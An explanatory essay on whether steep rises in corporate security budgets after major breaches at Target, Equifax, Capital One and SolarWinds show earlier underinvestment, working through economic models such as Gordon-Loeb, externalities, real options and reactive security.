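# Security spending after major breaches: does the jump show that firms had spent too little before?

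## Four breaches and how a security budget is set

A company's security budget is the money it plans to spend in a year on preventing, detecting and responding to attacks on its computer systems. After a large breach, in which intruders get into those systems and take data or plant software, the budget often rises steeply. Target, Equifax, Capital One and SolarWinds, all American companies breached between 2013 and 2020, reported extra security costs afterwards.

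The rise is hard to interpret, in large part because three explanations can all apply to the same company. The old budget may have been too small, and the company may have neglected a danger that it knew about or could easily have discovered. Managers may have learned from the attack how often attackers come or where the weak point lay, in which case both budgets were sensible when they set them. Or the company may be responding to regulators, courts, customers and shareholders, who want to see money spent after a scandal whether or not it makes the company much safer.

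If spending jumps after a breach because the company had neglected security, better-run companies would spend the money before a loss. Outsiders can't expect that if the jump comes from learning, because companies learn the lesson from the loss itself. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face the same choice about whether to spend before a loss, and a thief would need to copy their files only once.

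### The breaches

Target, one of the largest American retail chains, confirmed on 19 December 2013 that thieves had stolen some 40 million credit and debit card numbers. Three weeks later it said they had also taken the names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of up to 70 million customers. Allowing for overlap between the two groups, at most 98 million people were affected, according to *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014), a briefing for the US Congress. The thieves got in with credentials stolen from a small refrigeration contractor and installed software on the checkout terminals that copied card data before encryption, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Mikhail Shefel, a Moscow resident, later told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2024) that he had sold the stolen cards. He named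 a Ukrainian hacker as the organiser but offered no proof.

Equifax, a credit bureau, collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders. On 7 September 2017 it announced the theft of data on about 143 million US consumers, and it later raised the count to nearly 148 million, according to the consumer group PIRG's *Equifax Breach* (2018). The intruders used a known flaw in web software and went undetected for 76 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Made 9,000 Unauthorized Database Queries in Equifax Hack*. They stole names, birth dates and social security numbers. In 2020 a grand jury indicted four members of the Chinese military for the theft. The charges are allegations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*.

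Capital One, a Virginia bank, announced its breach on 29 July 2019, ten days after confirming the intrusion (UPI, 2019). The intruder reached data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of it from credit card applications going back to 2005. Capital One said that the intruder obtained no card account numbers or login credentials and that over 99% of social security numbers were not compromised. A court convicted Paige Thompson, a former Amazon Web Services engineer, and sentenced her to time served, five years of supervised release and $40.7 million in restitution (CyberScoop, *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*).

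In December 2020, the Texas software company SolarWinds disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, its network management program. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The attackers then broke further into the networks of a much smaller group and read email and documents. In February 2021, the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in that group. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

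### Who sets the budget

In most large companies the chief information security officer (CISO) asks for the money, the finance chief weighs the request against everything else the company could buy, and the board of directors approves the budget as a whole. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a University of Maryland study for the US Department of Homeland Security, start from the fact that security competes with other investments, so somebody has to show that its benefits exceed its costs. In the study's survey, finance chiefs were less confident than information and security chiefs that the firm could anticipate breaches or estimate what they would cost.

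Nobody can easily check the forecast either, because when security works, nothing happens. Suppose a programme cuts the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 5%. A company with the programme would have about a 60% chance of avoiding a serious breach for ten years, compared with about 35% for a company without it. Even ten years without a breach would therefore be weak evidence that the programme worked, and finance chiefs don't wait that long to judge spending.

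Gordon and colleagues also talked to eight security executives at telecommunications, power and financial firms. Those willing to give a figure put security at 3% to 12% of the IT budget. Much of that range seems to come from differing definitions, since some firms counted only dedicated security spending, while others added indirect costs such as hardware and salaries across the whole operation. A company at 12% may therefore be no better protected than one at 4%. A company can also raise its reported security spending by relabelling a server replacement it had already planned. Outsiders can't check for this in any post-breach announcement, because the firm itself supplies the figure for incremental spending (what it spends above what it would otherwise have spent) and they can't see the budget it would otherwise have had.

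When the executives talked about risk, they mostly meant expected loss, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by its cost, though they didn't necessarily calculate it. They said the benefits were hard to quantify, and they often decided by asking whether a project would reduce the risk of a breach, help with compliance, or resolve an auditor's complaint. One said he worried most about a single catastrophic breach, a worry that an average expresses poorly. Some had earned enough trust inside the firm that their projects usually got funded, and there was no consensus on what kind of analysis, if any, had been persuasive.

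Virtually all of the eight people interviewed said that a large amount of extra money commonly follows a breach. The sample is small, they spoke anonymously and guardedly, and security chiefs have an obvious interest in the view that they were underfunded before. Still, they agreed about the extra money more than about almost anything else in their budgets.

### How much would be enough

We can't call the old budget too small without some idea of the right size. The usual starting point is a model from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), in which a firm decides how much to add to its existing protection of one set of information, such as a customer list. The model uses three numbers: the probability t of an attack, the probability v that the attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and the loss λ if it succeeds. Gordon and Loeb write L for t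 × λ, so the expected loss before any new spending is v × L.

The firm then spends an amount z, which lowers the probability of a successful attack from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about this function. Information that nobody can breach stays that way, zero spending leaves the probability at v, and each further dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before. The firm wants to maximise

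[v − S(z, v)] × L − z,

the reduction in expected loss minus the cost of achieving it. At the best level of spending, the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1.

For example, a firm might face a 10% chance of an attack that would cost it $4 million and is certain to succeed if the firm spends nothing on security. Its expected loss is then $400,000. Spending z dollars on security lowers the attack's probability of success to 1/(1 + z/100,000), a function from one of the two families that Gordon and Loeb study. The first $100,000 halves that probability and so saves $200,000 in expected loss. A second $100,000 would cut it to a third and save only about $67,000 more. The firm should stop at $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss.

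At that point half of all attacks on the firm would still succeed. A firm can spend exactly the right amount and still suffer a breach, so a breach alone does not prove neglect. Suppose the firm comes to believe that the chance of an attack is 40% rather than 10%. Its expected loss is four times as large, and the same formula gives a best level of $300,000. Had it believed the chance was 2.5%, the best level of extra spending would have been zero. A change of belief can therefore lead to a large jump in spending, even from zero, without the firm having miscalculated before or after. The model can't be used to judge whether the earlier belief was reasonable, because it assumes the firm knows the probabilities from the start.

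The best-known result concerns the share of the expected loss worth spending. Gordon and Loeb's two families of functions are

S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1),

where α and β (at least 1) measure how productive security spending is. For every function in either family, the best level of spending stays below 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, and it is often far lower. In the second family, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the best level can be zero, and the firm does better to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability. So leaving a very weak system alone isn't necessarily careless, at least if this second family describes the system.

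The 37% figure is often quoted as a rule, but it doesn't hold for every function that meets Gordon and Loeb's assumptions. They proved it for their two families of functions and left the general case open. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found functions that meet all of the assumptions and for which the best level of spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Without a technical condition on the function's smoothness, it can approach 100%. These functions describe threats that a definite sum of money can remove almost entirely, which is not unusual. Mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to a much wider set of functions, as Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016) point out in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, but which function describes a given company's systems is an empirical question.

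The model has other limits. Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat, no fixed costs for new measures, and a firm that cares only about average outcomes. They explicitly exclude catastrophic losses, because a firm facing ruin would pay extra to avoid the risk. Their attacker doesn't react to the defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) lets the attacker choose a strategy too, and finds that the defender's best spending is generally well above the Gordon-Loeb level. The model also covers only one period. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) treats security as an asset that lasts several years, and finds that this justifies a larger investment in protection.

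*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) assumes that attacks come in bursts, so that one attack makes another more likely for a while. In this model, it makes sense to raise spending after any attack, because a failed attack raises the chance of more attacks as much as a successful one does. A company that ignores failed attacks and raises spending only after a successful one would need some other justification.

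The 37% figure is little help in judging the four companies, even where it holds, because a ceiling on sensible spending can show that a firm spent too much but not that it spent too little. It also can't be compared with the 3% to 12% from the Maryland interviews, which is a share of the IT budget, not of expected loss. The condition on the last dollar is more useful. To show that a firm neglected security, one must show that it passed up a measure that would have saved more in expected loss than it cost, given what the firm knew or could have learned at little expense at the time.

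### Enough for whom

Gordon and Loeb's model counts only the firm's own losses. Much of the harm from a breach falls on others, which economists call an externality. Target's breach shows how large this can be. The company reported $61 million in breach expenses for the quarter in which it disclosed the breach, and expected insurers to cover $44 million of that. The banks that had issued the stolen cards generally had to pay for fraudulent purchases and for replacement cards, at about $10 each. Weiss and Miller calculate $240 million to $600 million in fraud, using rates that a Visa executive gave Congress, and cite an industry analyst's estimate of $1.4 billion to $2.2 billion. These were early, rough figures, and lawsuits could shift some of the loss back to Target. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a budget based on Target's own losses would have left out most of the damage.

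The executives in the Maryland interviews described much the same practice. Their firms gave little or no thought to the harm a breach might do to others, unless the firms would have to pay for part of it.

"Too little" can mean two things. Private underinvestment is spending less than would have served the firm's own interest, given what it knew or could have learned at little expense. Social underinvestment is spending less than would be best once the losses of customers and everyone else are also counted. A firm can set the best security budget for its shareholders and still underinvest socially, and later versions of the Gordon-Loeb model quantify how far the privately and socially best budgets can differ.

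A jump in spending after a breach can mean that a firm had spent too little to protect consumers, or too little even for its own interest. Suppose a credit bureau has spent exactly what its own interest required, and after a breach a regulator threatens it with a large fine unless it does more. The bureau raises its security budget because harm to consumers now costs it money. Its managers had not misjudged the firm's interest, but the people in its files had too little protection all along. If the bureau had instead skipped a cheap repair that would have saved it money on any reasonable estimate, it would have failed its shareholders as well, even if no attacker had ever turned up.

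## The view that the jump shows earlier neglect

The simplest argument for neglect is that if the security measures a company buys after a breach were already on the market, worked, and were plainly affordable, the company could have bought them a year earlier. On this view, the old budget was too low, and the jump shows roughly by how much.

Gordon and colleagues argue along these lines in the Maryland study. They write that there is evidence that firms spend less than their own interest requires, even leaving aside the losses of outsiders. They point to Target, the bank JPMorgan Chase and Sony, which increased their security spending only after a major breach, though they say they took only "a cursory look" at these firms. The study also contains longer case histories of Target, JPMorgan Chase, the retailer Neiman Marcus and the security company RSA, based on company filings and testimony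 to Congress. In these cases too, spending rose steeply immediately after a significant breach. But in summing them up, Gordon and colleagues link the same kind of jump to a different explanation, calling it "in line with the wait-and-see approach", in which a firm can have good reason to hold money back until an attack comes.

The fact that a company could afford a measure also doesn't prove that it was neglectful to go without it. A large company can afford almost any single security product but would be foolish to buy them all. Skipping a measure was neglectful only if the measure was worth its price before anybody knew which attack would come. Some of the money spent after a breach also pays for investigators and emergency repairs, which a company without a breach doesn't need.

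### Losses that fall on others

In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon and colleagues add outsiders' losses to the Gordon-Loeb model. Write E for the outsiders' loss multiplied by the probability of an attack, just as L stands for the firm's own. For the firm and the outsiders together, the best level of spending is where

−(∂S/∂z) × (L + E) = 1.

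The firm stops spending earlier, when its last dollar saves it exactly one dollar. That dollar also saves outsiders E/L dollars, which the firm ignores. Each further dollar saves a little less than the one before, so the combined saving falls to one dollar only at a higher level of spending.

The firm in the earlier example faces a 10% chance of an attack that would cost it $4 million, and does best to spend $100,000 on security. Suppose the same attack would cost its customers and their banks another $12 million. The combined expected loss is then $1.6 million, and the best budget for everyone together is $300,000, which lets one attack in four succeed instead of one in two. The extra $200,000 saves outsiders $300,000 but saves the firm only $100,000, so a finance chief who turned down the larger budget would be acting in the shareholders' interest.

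Where the 37% rule holds, it now applies to the combined loss, so the ceiling on sensible spending rises by about 37% of the expected outside loss. Gordon and colleagues describe this as a limit on how far the best level of spending can rise, which is slightly too strong, because the best level can rise by more than that. With the same formula as in the example, a firm whose own expected loss is $100,000 should spend nothing. If there is also an expected outside loss of $44,000, the best level becomes $20,000, a rise of about 45% of the outside loss.

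A firm's disregard for outsiders' losses explains a low security budget better than it explains a jump after a breach. A firm that ignored its customers' losses before a breach has no obvious reason to consider them afterwards, unless courts, regulators or departing customers make it pay for them. It therefore matters how much of the outside loss comes back to the firm, which Farrow and Szanton estimate from legal cases in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (2016).

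The gap between a firm's interest in security and society's can be very large. Garcia and Horowitz (2006), in *The Potential for Underinvestment in Internet Security*, work through an invented case of two competing internet providers, each with $200 million of revenue at stake from customers who might leave after a security failure. An attack within five years is almost certain. A $50 million upgrade would cut the chance that the attack succeeds from 25% to about 12%, but it is worth only about $12 million to the provider, so neither buys it. With four competitors, the upgrade's value to a provider falls to about $6 million, because a provider that withstands the attack has to share the departing customers with more rivals. The providers also don't count the losses of shops that can't trade while the network is down.

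Firms can also spend less on security than would be best for society even when a breach harms only its victim. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams model this in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*. Each attack costs the attacker a fixed amount, and more attackers join in until the expected reward falls to that cost. They can't tell which targets are weak, so when one firm improves its defences, the expected reward from attacking any firm falls. Some attackers give up, and every other firm faces fewer attacks. The firm that paid for the improvement gets only a small part of this benefit. Pym and colleagues conclude that a regulator may need to set minimum levels of spending.

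Their real-world example is Conficker, a computer worm that infected 9 to 15 million machines at its peak in early 2009. It did little damage to the machines themselves, but its operators used them to send spam and attack other systems. Many of the machines were in call centres and other large offices, where removing the worm cost more than putting up with it. Many of these offices were therefore slow to act, and 1.7 million machines were still infected nearly four years after the worm's release.

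### A required minimum in a simulation

If the problem lies in the effects firms have on one another, better decisions by each firm won't solve it. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested this in a simulation with 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs (which lock up a victim's data and demand payment) and 200 insurers. The gangs start out about a thousandth as rich as the companies. In each round, every company invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever it expects to cost least in that round. Each gang then draws 100 companies at random and attacks if it expects a profit and can afford to.

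In the model, a company that spends 1% of its resources on security has a 28% chance of stopping an attack. Hastings and Sethumadhavan estimate that 1% is roughly the real-world average. Spending more raises the chance, with diminishing returns. Two-thirds of the spending is used up within the round, and the rest loses value over time.

When the companies chose for themselves, they lost everything in all 100 runs. Most did nothing in most rounds because that looked cheapest to each of them. Their defences soon decayed to almost nothing, and the gangs grew rich on the ransoms.

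Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every company to spend at least 1% of its resources on security in each round. The companies still ended with nothing, but they now spent most of their money on security and much less on ransoms. The gangs survived for about 700 rounds by attacking small, weak targets, and by then even the well-defended companies had spent all their money. With a 2% minimum, the average company could stop more than 70% of attacks by about the tenth round, when the gangs were still too poor to attack such well-defended targets. The attacks stopped, and the companies kept a sizeable part of their wealth. They also spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule. Minimums above 2% also stopped the attacks but wasted money, and compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

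The companies in the simulation always picked the option with the lowest expected loss, so bad judgment can't explain their ruin. A company that spent 2% on its own would not have escaped, because the gangs would have grown just as rich on the other companies' ransoms. Minimum spending helped because it applied to every company. The simulation is therefore evidence of underinvestment from society's standpoint, but it gives little reason to think that real managers misjudged their own company's interest.

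However, the companies look only one round ahead, although a third of their security spending keeps some value into later rounds. A company that counted the later savings would invest somewhat more for its own sake, so part of the shortfall may be private.

The 2% figure shouldn't guide real budgets. Hastings and Sethumadhavan don't claim strict realism, and in most of their runs the companies' wealth can't grow. When they let it grow by 1% or more a round, the companies outgrew their losses even with no protection. The result also depends on attackers needing to make a profit. Russia's foreign intelligence service, which the US government blames for the SolarWinds attack, doesn't have to fund its next operation with the proceeds of the last one.

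### How security competes for money

Anyone arguing that there was private neglect has to explain why a firm would act against its own interest. Gordon and colleagues explain it by how companies sort their projects into those expected to raise revenue, those expected to save money, and those that are compulsory. Executives favour projects expected to raise revenue because investors look for revenue growth.

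Security spending is hard to justify, even compared with other projects that save money. A manufacturer that replaces old machinery can measure the drop in its payroll, but the savings from a breach that never happened remain an estimate. Many managers who request security money also have a technical background and little training in finance, and they compete with colleagues who know how to present an investment. A firm harms itself if, for reasons like these, it chooses a new product worth $1 million over a security project worth $2 million. This explanation is plausible, but Gordon and colleagues present it as a hypothesis, and it doesn't show how far the typical budget falls short.

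Shareholders could correct the bias by punishing firms for breaches, but on average they don't punish them much. Richardson, Smith and Watson, who summarised their study *Much Ado about Nothing* (2019) for LSE Business Review, compared breached companies with similar companies that had not reported a breach. The breached companies' shares did about 0.3% worse around the announcement. *To Catch a Breach* (Adkison, 2020), an article about the study, reports that the sample covered 827 breaches at 417 companies and that the gap had closed by the twelfth day. The researchers also found no difference in later sales, profitability or audit fees. The exceptions were rare, enormous breaches such as the one at Equifax, which lost more than a third of its market value.

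Schlackl and Pethig (2024), in *Reactions to data breaches that pose (no) risk*, see a similar pattern across the literature, in which share prices dip but there don't seem to be lasting effects on companies or their customers. A commentary from New York University's Stern School of Business calls the lack of a reaction in share valuations "profoundly discouraging" for people who rely on market discipline.

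Other studies find larger losses, at least for some breaches. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, used news reports from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant effect on share prices overall, after correcting for the fact that affected companies' shares tend to move together and to swing more widely around an incident. Data breaches were an exception. Companies lost an average of 1.3% after them, or $1.9 billion in market value, and companies in the health sector lost 5.2%. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) covers share prices from 2022 to 2024 and reports lasting underperformance at companies whose incidents affected 10,000 people or more.

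Share prices may also be a poor measure of the damage, because they reflect investors' expectations and mood as well as the cost of a breach. In *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements*, Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026) used quarterly accounts instead and found sustained declines in earnings after attacks. "Much ado about nothing" now looks too strong as a general verdict, though most breaches still seem to cost the firm far less than the headlines suggest.

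Light penalties make it harder to show that firms spend too little for their own good. If a breach costs a firm little, a small security budget may be in its interest, even if its customers suffer badly. Maréchal and colleagues cite Sasha Romanosky's 2016 study of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the median incident cost $170,000, about as much as a typical firm spends on IT security in a year. The average was $6 million, because a few incidents were extremely expensive. These figures could mean that most firms already spend about the right amount for themselves.

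Jason Spaltro, then in charge of information security at Sony, reasoned the same way in 2007, according to Adkison. He refused to spend $10 million to prevent a possible $1 million loss. He was right on those numbers, so a critic would have to argue that $1 million was a careless estimate of what Sony stood to lose. The evidence from company accounts helps that kind of argument, because heavy, lasting costs to the firm make it more likely that a small budget was a mistake for the shareholders too.

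### Hindsight and earlier warnings

Seven years after Spaltro's remark, hackers carried out a massive breach of Sony Pictures. The breach doesn't prove him wrong, because a reasonable decision can still have a bad outcome. Gordon and colleagues accept this, writing that complete security would not be worth its cost even if a firm could achieve it.

The problem is worse because the firms we hear about are the ones that were breached. Suppose a measure costs $100,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million breach from 3% to 2%. It reduces the expected loss by only $50,000 a year, so a firm does better without it. If 1,000 firms skip the measure, about 30 will be breached in a given year, and the measure would have prevented about ten of those breaches. Investigators will find that each of those ten firms could have avoided a $5 million loss for $100,000, and they may well call that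 negligence. Nobody investigates the 970 firms that skipped the same measure and had no breach. Together the 1,000 firms saved $100 million and lost an extra $50 million, so skipping the measure was the right policy.

Gordon and colleagues' evidence from Target, JPMorgan Chase and Sony has this weakness because they chose companies that had already suffered a breach. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing breached firms with similar unbreached ones. For a single company, the best reply to the charge of hindsight is a warning from before the attack. Auditors had warned Sony Pictures, according to Adkison, and Equifax also failed to act on warnings. Private underinvestment depends on what managers knew or could easily have learned, and a warning on file is evidence of that.

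Hindsight also affects how we judge ignored warnings, though. Large companies get more warnings than they can act on, and a firm that ignores one and isn't breached attracts no attention. In the example above, a consultant could have recommended the measure to all thousand firms, and all of them would have been right to refuse. A general complaint that security is weak therefore proves little. A company that ignored a warning about a particular flaw that was cheap to fix is much harder to excuse, because the fix is worth making even if an attack is unlikely. Adkison doesn't report what Sony's auditors had found, so it is hard to tell which kind of warning Sony received.

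A company's own rules can be better evidence of neglect than an outsider's warning. If a company misses its own deadline for urgent repairs, that would be neglect on any reasonable definition. Nobody has to guess at the probability of an attack, because the company had already decided that the repairs were worth making. But the company may have had enough money for the repairs and failed to carry them out, in which case a larger budget after the breach is poor evidence that the old one was too small.

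## The view that waiting for an attack can be rational

Firms rarely know which attacks will come or what they will cost, and they learn something about both when an attack happens. A firm may therefore do better to hold back part of its security budget until then. Economists call the ability to delay an investment a real option. This option is worth more when the payoff is less certain and when the money spent is harder to recover. A firm that waits for this reason will raise its spending after an attack, much as a neglectful firm might.

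### A consulting contract that can wait

Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn applied this idea to security in 2003 with an invented example, which Gordon and colleagues work through again in the Maryland study. A firm has a tentative security budget of $2.5 million for the coming year. Its security chief can spend $1.5 million on basics such as firewalls and staff training without asking anyone, but needs the finance chief's approval to spend the other $1 million. The security chief wants to spend that $1 million on consultants, who charge the full amount even if they are hired for only part of the year, and give no refunds.

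The consultants would prevent breaches costing either $40,000 or $200,000 a month. The two figures are equally likely, and after one month the firm will know which is right. If it hires the consultants at once, it saves $120,000 a month on average, or $1.44 million over the year, which leaves $440,000 after the fee. If it waits a month, it can hire them only if the higher figure is right. It then saves $200,000 a month for 11 months and has $1.2 million left after the fee. If the lower figure is right, it doesn't hire them and pays no fee. Waiting is therefore worth $600,000 on average, which is $160,000 more than hiring at once. That difference is the value of the option to wait.

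If the consultants are worth hiring, waiting costs the firm $200,000 in the first month from breaches they would have prevented. But if they aren't, waiting saves the firm from paying $1 million for $480,000 of savings. The finance chief should therefore refuse the request at first and approve it if the first month goes badly. If it does, the firm's security spending would rise by two-thirds, from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, right after a costly run of breaches, even though nobody had made a mistake. The security chief, who takes the blame for breaches, would probably still have complained.

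In the example, waiting is rational only if the firm learns quickly. With the same numbers, a firm that needs two months to learn the true savings should still wait, but one that needs three should hire at once. A firm may well learn what small breaches cost from a month of them. But it can't learn much in a month, or even a year, about a disaster that happens once in 20 years on average, and it goes without the protection while it waits.

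For waiting to be the better choice, the fee also has to be impossible to recover. If the consultants charged a twelfth of the fee each month and the firm could cancel at any time, hiring them at once would be worth about $678,000, compared with $642,000 for waiting. Some security spending can be stopped or recovered because, as Gordon and Loeb point out, a firm can dismiss extra security staff and sell equipment and software.

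The firm in the example has also priced the consultants, budgeted for them and worked out what would lead it to spend the money. A company that had never considered a measure before its breach can't plausibly say it was waiting for the right moment to buy it.

### Learning from other firms' breaches

A firm doesn't have to wait for its own losses if it can learn from other firms. In the second version of the example, the firm joins an industry group whose members share detailed reports of their breaches and responses. Membership is free only for firms that share their own information. The security chief can now use the other members' reports to predict with 85% accuracy whether the consultants' savings will be high or low.

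If the reports point to high savings, the firm hires the consultants at once and gains $1.112 million on average. If they point to low savings, it waits a month in case the reports are wrong, which is worth $180,000 on average. Both kinds of report are equally likely, so the firm can expect $646,000, which is $46,000 more than by waiting for its own breaches. If the reports were right less than about 72% of the time, the firm would do better to wait even when they pointed to high savings.

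Gordon and colleagues expect such information to be most accurate when it comes from similar firms in the same industry. They also note that Target joined the financial sector's information-sharing group after its breach. Joining earlier might not have prevented the breach, but the example shows why it matters whether a company looked at what was happening to others. When thieves have already stolen card data from several of a retailer's competitors, the retailer can learn about the threat at little cost. If it waits for its own breach before taking card theft seriously, it gets that information at a much higher cost.

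### Letting the attacker find the weakest link

The firm with the consultants is unsure how much attacks cost, while the firm in Böhme and Moore's (2010) "iterated weakest link" model is unsure where the attack will come. This firm owns an asset worth $1 million that earns 5% each round. There are 25 ways to attack the asset, and the firm can block each with a matching defence whose price it knows. In every round the attacker finds the cheapest unblocked attack and carries it out if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the firm $25,000, or 2.5% of the asset. The firm survives this easily and can block the same attack in later rounds.

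The attacker knows what each attack costs to carry out, but the firm has only estimates, which start at $15,000 for the cheapest attack and rise in steps of $1,000. If the estimates are exactly right, the firm blocks the 11 cheapest attacks and suffers no others. This makes sense if the attacker gains what the firm loses, because the twelfth attack would cost $26,000 and bring in only $25,000.

Böhme and Moore then let the true costs vary around the estimates, with σ measuring how widely they vary. They compare a firm that must choose all its defences at the start with a firm that can add more later.

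| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 4 | σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All defences chosen at the start** | | | | |
| Number of defences | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Defences can be added later** | | | | |
| Defences built before any attack | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
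| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

With a little uncertainty (σ = 1), the firm that has only one chance to build defences builds 12, one more than before, as a precaution. The firm that can add defences later starts with nine. It suffers more attacks but earns a much better return on its security spending, because it spends less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. Böhme and Moore conclude that some of the breaches in the news may be a side effect of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures.

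With more uncertainty, the firm that has only one chance to buy defences buys none, because it has too little idea where the attack will come for any set to be worth buying. It suffers an attack in every round. The firm that can react later still builds seven defences in advance, or three when the uncertainty is greatest. In these cases, being able to react later leads to more protection even at the start.

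British banks went through something like this when they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. They correctly expected less fraud in shops and less use of lost or stolen cards for fraud in Britain. But they didn't foresee how quickly criminals would move to cash machines abroad, which lacked the new protection, and to payments made without the card present. Many banks later gave customers devices that check the PIN for online payments. The banks may well have been right to start with shops, since they could see where the fraud went next and no single fraud threatened their survival.

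Böhme and Moore call the low initial spending "under-investment" because it falls short of what technical experts would like. But it serves the firm's own interest, so it isn't private underinvestment. They say it can be rational even when the firm knows about a threat and could buy a defence against it. A firm that knew about a weakness before an attack was therefore not necessarily wrong to leave it unfixed.

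Whether waiting is rational depends partly on how easy the company thought the weakness was to exploit. Even with the greatest uncertainty in the table, the firm blocks three attacks before anybody has tried them, choosing those it expects to be cheapest for the attacker. The model therefore doesn't justify leaving the most obvious way in unguarded. It also doesn't explain very large jumps in spending. If each defence costs about the same, a firm that starts with nine and adds one after an attack raises its spending by a ninth.

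Böhme and Moore also tried a version in which the firm can't recover what it spends on setting up a defence. With moderate uncertainty, this made the firm build more defences in advance, whereas with the consultants the lack of a refund was a reason to wait. So it seems unsafe to excuse a low budget just because security spending is hard to reverse.

### A defender who only reacts

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) goes further and studies a defender who spends nothing on any part of a system until someone has attacked that part. The paper models the system as a network of links. An attacker might follow one link from the internet to a web server and another from there to a database of card numbers, collecting a reward at each stop. The defender divides a fixed budget among the links. The more money a link gets, the more it costs the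 attacker to use, though some links need more money for the same effect.

Barth and colleagues assume conditions that are difficult for the defender. The attacker chooses a route after seeing how the defender has divided the budget, and doesn't have to behave rationally. The defender starts with no knowledge of the links and discovers each one only when an attacker uses it.

After each attack, the defender multiplies the weight of every link on the attacker's route by a factor greater than one, which is larger for links that are easier to defend. The other weights stay the same. The defender then divides the whole budget in proportion to the weights, so money gradually shifts from links that attackers have stopped using to links they use repeatedly. Unless many new links turn up, the factor moves towards one as attacks accumulate, so the defender reacts less to the thousandth attack than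 to the tenth.

The standard of comparison is the best fixed division of the same budget by someone who knew the whole system in advance. Write B for the budget, N for the number of links and T for the number of attacks, and m for the average of one divided by each link's difficulty. Barth and colleagues prove that the attacker's average profit against the learning defender exceeds the profit against the best fixed defence by at most

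B × √(ln N / 2T) + B × (ln N + m) / T.

Both parts shrink towards zero as attacks continue, so a defender who only reacts to attacks will eventually do about as well as one who follows the best fixed plan.

The guarantee can take many attacks to become useful. For a system with 100 links and m equal to 1, the formula limits the gap to about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks and 21% after 100. After ten attacks the limit is larger than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing. Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return (the payoff divided by the cost), but it needs even more attacks. With 100 links and a single way in that is as easy to defend as the model allows, the proof guarantees a result within 10% of the best fixed defence only after about 47,000 attacks. These are worst-case figures, and the learning defender may well get there much sooner. Still, the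 guarantees are much more useful to a bank that deals with card fraud every day than to a company that has one serious breach in a decade.

Reacting can also beat planning when the planner has misjudged the attackers. Suppose a company has ten databases that look equally attractive, but thieves want only one of them. A planner who doesn't know which one they want will spread the budget evenly, and the thieves' return will be ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected that database. A defender who learns from attacks soon finds out which one it is. Similarly, a software company that discovers five equally serious flaws in its product might do best to concentrate on the one attackers are using.

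Barth and colleagues state two conditions for their result. First, no single attack can be catastrophic, because after a final loss there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. They give the theft of credit card numbers as an example of a loss that a firm can survive. Second, the defender must be able to reallocate its budget freely, for example by moving staff from firewall rules to database access. The model also requires the defender to see attacks. Equifax could learn nothing from its intruders during the 76 days it failed to notice them. Barth and colleagues therefore advise security chiefs to invest in monitoring and fast response, so a company that had neither before its breach was poorly placed to wait for attacks.

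The total budget is fixed in this model, and the defender moves money from other links to the ones under attack. The result therefore supports changing how a firm divides its security budget after an attack, but not raising the total. It also doesn't show that the original total was large enough, because the ideal planner has the same amount to spend.

Barth and colleagues also warn against overreacting to the latest attack. In one of their examples, attackers can break into a web server for a small reward, then go on to a database for a larger one, and the best defence spends half the budget on each step. If the firm moves its whole budget to the database, perhaps after a theft there, attackers can take over the web server at no cost. They recommend taking all past attacks into account, with steadily less weight on older ones.

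### How large a jump one breach can justify

A firm should raise its total spending after an attack only if the attack changes its view of the danger. Callegaro and colleagues' model of clustered attacks illustrates this. If attacks arrive independently at a constant rate that the firm already knows, the firm learns nothing new about the danger from an attack, so it does best to make a spending plan in advance and keep to it. If attacks come in clusters, adjusting spending in response to them gives a firm with little protection about 15% more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending, and a well-protected firm about 3% more.

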